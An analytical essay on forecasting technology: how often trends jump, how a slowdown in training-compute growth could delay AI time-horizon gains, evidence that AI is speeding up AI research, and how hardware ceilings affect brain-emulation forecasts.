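AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it is ahead of the previous trend, so a large jump can count for little if the trend was already steep. A tenfold increase in operations per dollar overnight would transform computing, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. Steepness also matters within a single record, as in the case AI Impacts (2022) added on the highest altitude reached by a person. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight was 23 years ahead of the trend. Seven years later, Apollo 8 took its crew more than a thousand times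 as high as Gagarin, but it was only five years ahead because the record had been rising so steeply by then.

AI Impacts found no discontinuity in its two AI cases. Chess programs were at most about four years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead, but there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. These findings are weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly, because four years of progress in such a fast-moving field can be a very large advance.

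### From a list of jumps to a frequency

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and these discontinuities account for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. Grace estimates that a trend had an average of 0.001 of them per year, which would mean a 5% chance of at least one in 50 years. Pooling the years of all the measures gives a much lower rate, around 0.0002 per year, because some series include thousands of years with poor data.

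AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so none of these figures is a base rate for technology in general. The group calls its result a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The researchers also examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, but this opposite bias is smaller.

The 16 trends that track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Data transmission and particle accelerators, for instance, progressed without any. Grace warns that the difference may arise because product features are easier to measure, or because the group was good at picking out ones that jump.

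Even so, the study led Grace to think large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common", partly because the researchers kept finding them where they weren't looking. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had earlier described jumps of more than about ten years as rare.

### A less biased sample

Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors presumably hadn't chosen them for their jumps. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever advanced abruptly. Nineteen had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

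Sempere made those judgements quickly, and more careful measurement has confirmed fewer than half of the ones checked. A member of AI Impacts replied that the group had investigated eight of the same technologies. Sempere had listed seven of those as big discontinuities, but AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in only three. If the same share of Sempere's 12 held up, that would leave about five in 50, or 10%.

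Sempere reached a similar figure by assuming that a third of the 12 would hold up. The first big jump in a technology came, on average, 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. From this Sempere estimated a yearly chance of a big jump of about 1% for technologies that jump at all, and 0.1% for technologies in general. That matches Grace's annual rate, but the agreement is weak evidence for the rate, because Sempere seems to have taken the one-third from AI Impacts' 32%.

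For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, but admitted that the adjustment had no principled basis. One commenter showed how hard it would be to meet that definition through spending alone. A secret five-year project costing $1 trillion would have been 10,000 times as expensive as the AI projects of 2020. At the rate training compute was then growing, that would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead.

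Another commenter thought the exercise was close to useless, because almost anything looks continuous to someone who studies enough variables in hindsight. The commenter cared instead about whether an advance takes other people by surprise. This is a fair objection to using the counts to measure how disruptive technology is, but it matters less for extrapolation, which depends on whether a measured quantity stayed near its trend.

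In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (2021), Bensinger, Shah and colleagues disagreed about whether historical rates are any guide to AI. Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 learning that new physics would one day allow bombs that destroy cities. Bensinger argued that how much damage such a bomb could do depends on physics, and that the history of ship and building sizes would be almost no help in predicting it. Shah preferred to start from a base rate of about 5% and adjust it as details became known. Shah thought new physics would justify a large adjustment, but saw nothing comparable in AI.

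Sempere objected that the base rate should be 24%. Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought a jump at one particular stage of AI development was much less likely. This distinction is essential for a forecast with a date, because a technology may well jump at some point in a century and still be very unlikely to do so in the next five years.

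### Do jumps end plateaus?

AI Impacts did not classify trends by whether they had stalled before a jump, so its study cannot show how often plateaus end in a jump. The descriptions of the ten largest robust events allow only a rough count of how many followed a plateau.

Two of the jumps followed a near-standstill. The tallest structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres in 7,000 years before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, and explosives had barely improved in centuries before nuclear weapons. Five jumps followed recent progress. Warships were growing quickly before the *Great Eastern*, and steamships were getting faster before both the first cable and the 1919 flight. The second cable came eight years after the first, and YBCO came a year after the previous record. There is too little information to classify the Paris Gun, the bridge and the missile.

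Few of the ten depended on new physics. Nuclear weapons clearly did, since scientists had discovered fission only in 1938. YBCO is a borderline case, because it belonged to a class of superconductors discovered the year before. The first cable, the transatlantic flight and the missile each applied an existing technology to a task that a slower one had dominated. The other five were larger or better versions of things people already knew how to build.

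Superconductors are the most useful case for predicting plateaus. The record temperature for superconductivity had been stuck at 23 K since 1973, and physicists took the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. The trend and the theory both suggested a ceiling, but the new ceramics passed it within months. The theoretical limit applied only to the mechanism that the theory described.

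AI Impacts' method also hides many escapes from plateaus, because it subtracts the time since the last record. The 1986 advance in superconductors from 23 to 35 K was worth about 39 years of progress at the earlier rate, but 13 years had passed since the last record, so it counted as a discontinuity of 26 years. If a trend stops for a century and then makes up all the lost progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. By this measure, the jet record of 1945 was only about two years ahead of the earlier airspeed trend, even though jets ended the propeller's plateau.

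Progress in superconductors later stalled again. Holm reports in *A Physicist Broke His Own 30-Year-Old Superconductivity Record* that the record temperature at ordinary pressure stood at 133 K from 1993 until Ching-Wu Chu raised it to 151 K. AI Impacts puts the rate of progress after YBCO at 5.7 K a year, so a gain that took about thirty years equals about three years of progress at that rate. It ended a long plateau but was far from a discontinuity.

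Changes in the growth rate may matter more to a forecaster than jumps. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come. Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and some of it is a product of the method, which measures jumps against the old trend. If the record temperature for superconductors had started rising by 5.7 K a year instead of 0.41 K, without any jump, a new record one year later would still have been 13 years ahead of the old trend. Epoch AI's finding that AI capabilities have accelerated avoids this problem because Epoch tested directly for a change in slope.

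Fast progress after a jump does not always last. Egyptian builders went from 62.5-metre to 146.5-metre structures in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. A collection of jumps leaves out every plateau that never ended. To measure how often plateaus end, researchers would need to start with a list of stalled trends and count how many resumed.

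## What would slower growth in computing do to AI timelines?

Progress in AI has relied on rapid growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Much of that growth came from developers spending more money, so it could slow even if chips kept improving.

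If the share of hardware that a developer devotes to training stays the same, then

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Suppose that training compute grows 3.55-fold a year, a little below Epoch AI's estimate, and that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, which is close to the recent trend for GPUs. Spending then has to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Compute gains a factor of ten in

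ln 10 / ln 3.55 = 1.8 years

If spending stopped growing, developers would still spend the same amount on chips each year, but growth would come only from the 1.4-fold annual improvement. A tenfold increase would then take 6.8 years.

If AI capabilities slowed in the same proportion, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate, would double about every 26 months. The same calculation works for milder cases:

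| Case | Growth in compute per year | Time to gain a factor of ten | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips both keep improving | 3.55-fold | 1.8 years | 7 months |
| Spending growth slows to 1.8-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Chips stop improving | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 26 months |

If price-performance stopped improving entirely, growth in computing would slow much less than if spending stopped growing, because rising spending accounts for nearly three-quarters of that growth on a log scale.

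### Money

Spending is still rising fast. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists 2026 capital spending plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Some of it pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

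This is 1.8-fold growth, already less than the 2.5-fold growth in the example. A single AI developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, but developers cannot all do this at once. Even 1.8-fold growth would bring the four companies' spending to nearly $8 trillion in 2030, more than 6% of the world economy's current annual output.

Lenders are already supplying part of the money. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

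AI revenue could replace borrowing if it grows quickly enough, so the financial limit depends on customers as well as lenders. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that revenue growth has since sped up because of Anthropic, but warns that Anthropic may slow to the pace of the field now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

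### Longer construction times

Money also takes longer to turn into computing power as projects grow. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the finished model, at different scales of investment:

| What the expansion requires | Investment by one laboratory | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
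| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to pay for one stage of computing growth, see what it earns, and only then commit to the next. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 met with disbelief. Each stage takes longer than the last, so growth slows. Lead times would not matter much if investors paid for everything at once.

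Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, so it would have needed a little over five 2.2-fold steps to reach $1 trillion. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it makes every later step about four months longer. Over five steps, this adds between four and six years, which agrees with Epoch AI's result that a trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed from about 2030 to about 2035.

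Builders sometimes go much faster. xAI completed its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, while most projects of that size take one to two years. A government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might shorten lead times further, and developers can apply for permits before they have the funding. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large as it estimates but doesn't expect faster building to prevent a slowdown.

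A power plant or chip factory is also harder to speed up than a data centre. The Colossus data centre needed about 300 MW. A site ten times as large needs its own power station, and the largest American plants have taken two to six years to build. Chip factories also take years to expand, and in the memory shortage of 2026 demand grew faster than they could.

### Why time horizons might slow in proportion

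*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reason to expect capabilities to slow in step with compute. It uses two equations. In the first, an AI model's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Doubling A halves the training compute needed for the same result.

The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how quickly algorithms improve:

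yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stops growing, the bottom of the fraction keeps rising and the top doesn't, so algorithmic progress slows down. Progress can stay steady only if the top and bottom rise together, which happens when A's growth rate is λ/β times that of E. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so they add up when quantities multiply.)

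If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's compute, both grow at the same rate, and

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The constant γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The factors multiplying the growth rate of compute are all constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Slower growth in compute slows progress because it means both smaller training runs and fewer experiments to improve the algorithms.

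The result requires γ to be constant, so that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from OpenAI's record, in which both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. They also tested it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope on a log plot explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute made the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

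They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off at the largest sizes. The test also measures only how time horizons respond to training compute when algorithms stay the same. It doesn't test whether algorithms would stop improving without more experiments, which is the assumption that matters most for a slowdown. Staff and revenue also grew quickly in those years, so two straight lines on a log plot cannot show which input was responsible.

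### The projected delays

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate. In their projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

With slower growth in computing, an AI model with a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder targets have longer delays because AI reaches them later, after more time in the slow period. If the levelling off at the largest sizes is real, the delays grow, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

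These dates already look too late, because GPT-6 Astra reached the one-week milestone by November 2026, earlier than even the projection without a slowdown. The predicted slowdown could still happen, since it was not due until 2028, but the early result casts doubt on the proportional rule. Time horizons have recently doubled about twice as fast as in the original trend, so by that rule the growth rate of compute should have roughly doubled too.

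### Getting more from the same chips

The opposing view is that better software can keep AI improving when hardware growth slows. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

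Only part of that comes from algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open models, which any company can run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, an improvement of about 3-fold a year remained.

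Whitfill and colleagues estimate from time horizons that software improves by a similar 3.5-fold a year, although their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If software kept improving at that rate after spending stopped growing, whatever happened to experiments, effective compute would grow 3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9-fold a year instead of 12.4-fold. A seven-month doubling time would then lengthen to 11 months rather than 26.

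Making existing abilities cheaper is not quite the same as creating new ones, though. Developers often train a small, cheap model on the output of a larger one, which somebody has to pay for first. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, because the newest models are bigger and reason for longer. Developers have spent the savings on better performance.

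### AI as the researcher

Falling prices could matter most inside the AI companies, where the same chips can run more AI researchers each year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled to 46%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so AI labour uses a lot of compute.

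The best evidence that this labour speeds up progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other companies.

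If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

1. Effective compute depends on both software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold.
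3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which fits. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and step 2 assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before.

### How much do software gains depend on experiments?

Tadepalli (2026) rejects that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

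One of the models behind this argument, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much labour, with the same compute, makes software progress 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. If compute also rises tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration is partly a result of hardware growth. That would help to support the proportional rule, because Whitfill and colleagues count compute for experiments as well as for training. METR's finding about training compute alone can't settle the question.

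Whitfill and colleagues tried adding labour to their model and found that it made little difference. Halving compute growth then cut growth in time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that only human staff grew, by 1.6-fold a year. With their figures, a freeze in spending would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to about 18. Total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow about 11-fold every year to fully offset the freeze. A 10-fold speed-up like the one Cotra infers would make up for roughly one year of lost compute growth, and another 10-fold speed-up would be needed the next year.

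A company could also hide a freeze for a while by moving compute from experiments to training. If training started with a tenth of the total, the share Whitfill and colleagues use in one of their checks, raising that share to 64% would keep training compute growing 3.55-fold a year for two years. Over those two years, compute for experiments would shrink by about a fifth instead of growing nearly 13-fold. Models would keep getting bigger on schedule, and any slowdown in algorithmic progress would show up later. Epoch AI likewise thinks that reallocation could sustain fast growth in training compute for only one or two years after growth in total compute slows.

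### A model with both effects

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines these arguments in a simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from METR's time horizons but extrapolates them by effective compute instead of by date. Slower growth in chips or staff therefore slows the projected growth in time horizons, while automated research speeds it up.

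The simulation first estimates when AI could replace all of a company's programmers. Faster coding then speeds up research, but with diminishing returns, because the programs still have to wait for compute. Further acceleration depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to choose experiments well and learn from them. An AI with better taste makes more progress per experiment, which can partly make up for having fewer chips.

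If only taste improves after research becomes fully automatic, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. This is a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that algorithms improve only as fast as experiments allow, and they say their forecast would stop applying if such a singularity began.

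Slower growth in compute and staff pushed the forecast date of a superhuman coder about a year later than in the group's earlier model. Including compute for experiments added roughly another year. Events have since moved the forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, while Eli Lifland's was still January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

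METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed their minds more sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret it as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance by November 2026. All of them now expect AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

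This forecast depends heavily on one company and on METR's tentative figure of 80%. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is below about 1.5-fold, and the case for 2027 is weaker. It is still informative that their earlier forecast failed, because that model already included compute bottlenecks and progress was faster than it allowed.

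### Different assumptions, different dates

Suppose that spending had stopped growing in November 2026, when the longest time horizon was about 40 hours, and that the previous doubling time was seven months. The dates for longer horizons depend on what happens to software:

| What happens | Doubling time | One-month horizon (167 hours) | One-year horizon (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze in spending | 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
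| Freeze; software slows in proportion to compute | 26 months | Mid-2031 | 2039 |
| Freeze; human research staff keep growing | 18 months | Early 2030 | Mid-2035 |
| Freeze; software keeps improving 3.5-fold a year | 11 months | Late 2028 | Early 2032 |
| Freeze; AI makes software improve 1.7 times as fast | 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, every wait would be about half as long, but the longest would still be nearly four times the shortest.

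For AI to fully replace the lost spending, as in the last row, software would have to improve almost 9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. That is a smaller acceleration than Cotra infers for Anthropic, but Anthropic's compute was growing at the time. Nobody has shown that software can improve that fast on a fixed stock of chips, and Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

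The timing of the slowdown also matters. Shortages of chip factories and power plants probably won't slow growth in compute much before 2028. If fully automated AI research arrives in 2027, the slowdown will come too late to delay it, though it could still limit how fast AI improves afterwards. If automation takes until the 2030s, most of the remaining progress will have to happen while compute grows more slowly, and a forecast that ignores this could be wrong by many years.

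### What would separate the two views?

The most useful figure would be how much compute each company uses for experiments, reported separately from training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI. With several years of both figures, outsiders could check whether progress continues at the same pace when compute for experiments grows more slowly. If it does, software can substitute for hardware, but if progress slows within a year or so, the proportional rule is closer to the truth.

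Better measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers would also help. Anthropic's employees reported a 4-fold speed-up in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found only a 1.04- to 1.2-fold speed-up for developers using AI, according to Lifland and colleagues. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Even so, the gap is too wide to support a precise forecast.

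Companies could test the central question by giving similar research teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute, then comparing the improvements the teams find. They would need to check the results at full scale, since an algorithm that works well in a small experiment can lose its advantage in a large training run.

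## How do possible hardware ceilings change forecasts of brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation needs a very powerful computer, so slower hardware progress would delay it and a permanent ceiling could rule it out. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, estimated how much this matters. The model drew each uncertain quantity at random, calculated when emulation would arrive, if at all, and repeated this 100,000 times to see how often each result occurred.

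### How the model works

Each run goes through seven steps:

1. Pick the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average is detailed electrophysiology, meaning the currents and voltages inside each neuron, with a spread of one level on the roadmap's scale. This determines how many operations per second the computer must perform.
2. Pick a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with the same chance for each tenfold range.
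3. Pick a future for computing. The model takes historical data on computing power per dollar, draws the same number of points from them at random (so some appear twice and others not at all), and fits a sigmoid.
4. Find the year in which the budget buys enough computing power. If the sigmoid levels off too low, that year never comes.
5. Pick the year in which serious work on scanning begins, at any time in the next 30 years. Success follows after about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
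6. Pick the year in which neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. This work begins in the same year as the scanning, but its length varies more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Most of these distributions are Sandberg's own guesses, and he advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

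In the main version of the model, hardware never became good enough for emulation in 20% of the runs. In the other runs, the median date for emulation was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Emulation was unlikely ever to be feasible if it needed more than about 10^33 operations a second, roughly enough to simulate the brain's proteins.

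A model later than the 2008 roadmap gives a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, assuming emulation arrives at all. If futures in which it never arrives are included, the chance by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. People still quote the 2064 date without this condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does so and credits the estimate to the roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom instead concluded that emulation would be possible before mid-century if trends and investment held up.

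Which requirement is met last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and the first human emulation will take most of a large budget. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could be sudden, and computers would already be cheap enough to run many copies. In the most extreme quarter of results, $1 million would pay for at least several billion emulations as soon as the first one worked. Sandberg questions how much weight such results deserve.

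### The growth rate mattered more than the ceiling

Sandberg's main version uses computing data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. He also ran the model with older data from the economist William Nordhaus, and with a pure exponential in place of the sigmoid:

| Computing data and curve | Runs in which hardware is never good enough | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of the dates | Most often last |
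|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, sigmoid | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware |
| Nordhaus, sigmoid | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience |
| Exponential | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Hardware |

The Nordhaus data give a much lower ceiling, with the median computing power per dollar in 2100 about a trillion times lower than in the main version. Yet among runs that reach emulation, the median date is five years earlier. This is partly because the runs that need the most computing power, which would have had the latest dates, fail under a low ceiling and drop out of the median. The Nordhaus curves also rise faster at first, so even with failures included, they give about a 5% chance of emulation by 2040, compared with 2% in the main version. But since more than half of the Nordhaus runs fail, their median outcome with failures included is that emulation never arrives.

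The exponential result is more surprising, because the median date is 51 years later than in the main version even though an exponential has no ceiling and every run eventually succeeds. An exponential has a single growth rate for the whole record, and the slower progress of computing's early decades lowers that rate. Sandberg's sigmoid is S-shaped on a log plot, so its growth rate can rise before it falls. This lets it follow the faster growth in his data after 2000, and most runs reach the computing power they need before the curve flattens.

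With failures included, the sigmoid gives a 60% chance of emulation by 2080, while the exponential doesn't reach 25% until 2101. Assuming the slower rate lowers the forecast chance of emulation this century far more than assuming a ceiling does.

Forecasts of brain emulation depend on how fast computing power per dollar grows. The evidence for a speed-up after 2000 covers only a few years, and later GPU prices showed a slowdown instead. If an emulation needed a trillion times as much computing power per dollar as we have today, the wait would be 100 years at the 2006–2021 rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, or 68 years at the rate since 2023 of one doubling every 1.7 years.

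The ceilings are barely better than guesses. The 90% interval for computing power per dollar in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second, a range of 37 orders of magnitude. The upper end is physically absurd. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10^40 operations a second per kilogram for a computer that stores its bits in individual atoms, so one dollar would have to buy 3 trillion kilograms of that computer to reach the upper end.

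### Would computing stop getting cheaper for ever?

The economist Robin Hanson liked the idea of the model but rejected its ceiling. He was responding to an earlier version, based on the Nordhaus data, in which the cost of computing nearly reached its floor by about 2040. Hanson accepted that physical quantities have limits and that costs may fall more slowly in future, but he found it wildly implausible that costs would soon stop falling for good, especially while artificial computing still cost far more than biological computing. He also objected to the model's fixed range of budgets, which seemed to imply that economic growth would end.

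One reader answered that emulation is an unusually wasteful way to compute. A brain's proteins behave as they do without any calculation, but a computer has to calculate their behaviour, which takes far more work. Growing brains could therefore stay cheaper than emulating them, even if computers beat brains at everything else. This argument is good if an emulation has to include proteins, but weaker if neurons' electrical activity is enough.

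Sandberg's later version moves partway towards Hanson's view. He calls the sigmoid pessimistic because it assumes that physical limits imply a minimum price per operation. He writes that this is "not obviously true", since a rich enough civilisation might afford vast resources, and he added the exponential version to test this assumption. He was wary of fitting separate exponentials to different periods, because a modeller who can place a break near the end of the data, or after it, can produce almost any future growth rate.

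Hanson is probably right that "never" is too strong, but his corrections change forecasts for this century less. Suppose price-performance levels off in 2040 at a millionth of what an emulation needs. If budgets grow 3% a year, they take 467 years to make up the shortfall. If price-performance instead continues to double every seven years, the pessimistic rate for a world in which only transistor prices improve, the same budget growth closes the gap in about 107 years, which moves the date from never to the middle of the next century.

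### Is hardware still the main constraint?

Recent estimates suggest that the hardware for Sandberg's central case is nearly available. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay that draws on Zanichelli and colleagues' review, considers a model in which each neuron has five electrical compartments. If the computer updates every synapse at every step, running the model in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 200,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all these updates change nothing. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it makes the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster.

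Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, even inactive ones. The essay estimates that this takes 3–5 petabytes and that an emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs. The GPU count looks slightly too low, since an H100 holds 80 GB and 3–5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $1.1–1.9 billion, just above Sandberg's largest budget. xAI's Colossus data centre already has more than 100,000 GPUs.

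Sandberg left memory out of his model because he expected computers to have enough of it many years before they had enough processing power. Memory has instead lagged behind processing power, so forecasters should extend the memory trend. Memory capacity per dollar of GPU has doubled only about every eight years. If an emulation needed ten times as much memory as these estimates, it would take about 27 years for that much memory to fall to the same price. Ten times as much processing power would take about eight years, at a doubling time of 2.5 years.

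Communication between chips can also limit an emulation's speed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mainly because the GPUs were waiting for messages from one another. A slow emulation could still be useful for research. Sandberg's model requires real-time speed, and a project that accepted a hundredth of that speed would need only a hundredth of the processing power. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, such a project could begin about 17 years earlier.

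The biggest uncertainty about hardware is still the level of detail an emulation needs. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way, a figure that *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts. Such a system might not reproduce a particular brain's internal workings, so it might not count as an emulation. The five-compartment model needs 14,000 times as much computing power. Sandberg's threshold of 10^33 operations, around the level of proteins, is another 70 trillion times higher. Closing that last gap would take 46 doublings of computing power, or 115 years at 2.5 years per doubling.

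Neuroscientists disagree about where in this range the answer lies. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 of them. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, rather than in molecular details. But most also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. If molecules only help to set the strength of each synapse, an emulation could use those measurements without simulating every molecule's movement, so they would add a lot of work to scanning but comparatively little to computing.

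### The shortage of data

Hardware is no longer an obstacle to emulating small animals. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron needs at most about 10 million operations a second, so the 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* need at most about 3 billion. Desktop computers reached that speed about twenty years ago, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of a worm.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that the main barrier to better models "is not hardware or algorithms", but a lack of good experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers often can't determine a model's settings even from a good recording, because different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow down the settings by switching particular neurons on or off and watching how the rest respond. The surveyed neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 40% that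 an emulation built from only a preserved brain and general data from the same species could in theory reproduce the original animal's memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain cells.

Sandberg's model includes this problem in neuroscience and assumes that a solution exists. That part of the model now looks more important than its 35% share suggests, because the hardware for the central case is almost ready but the data are not.

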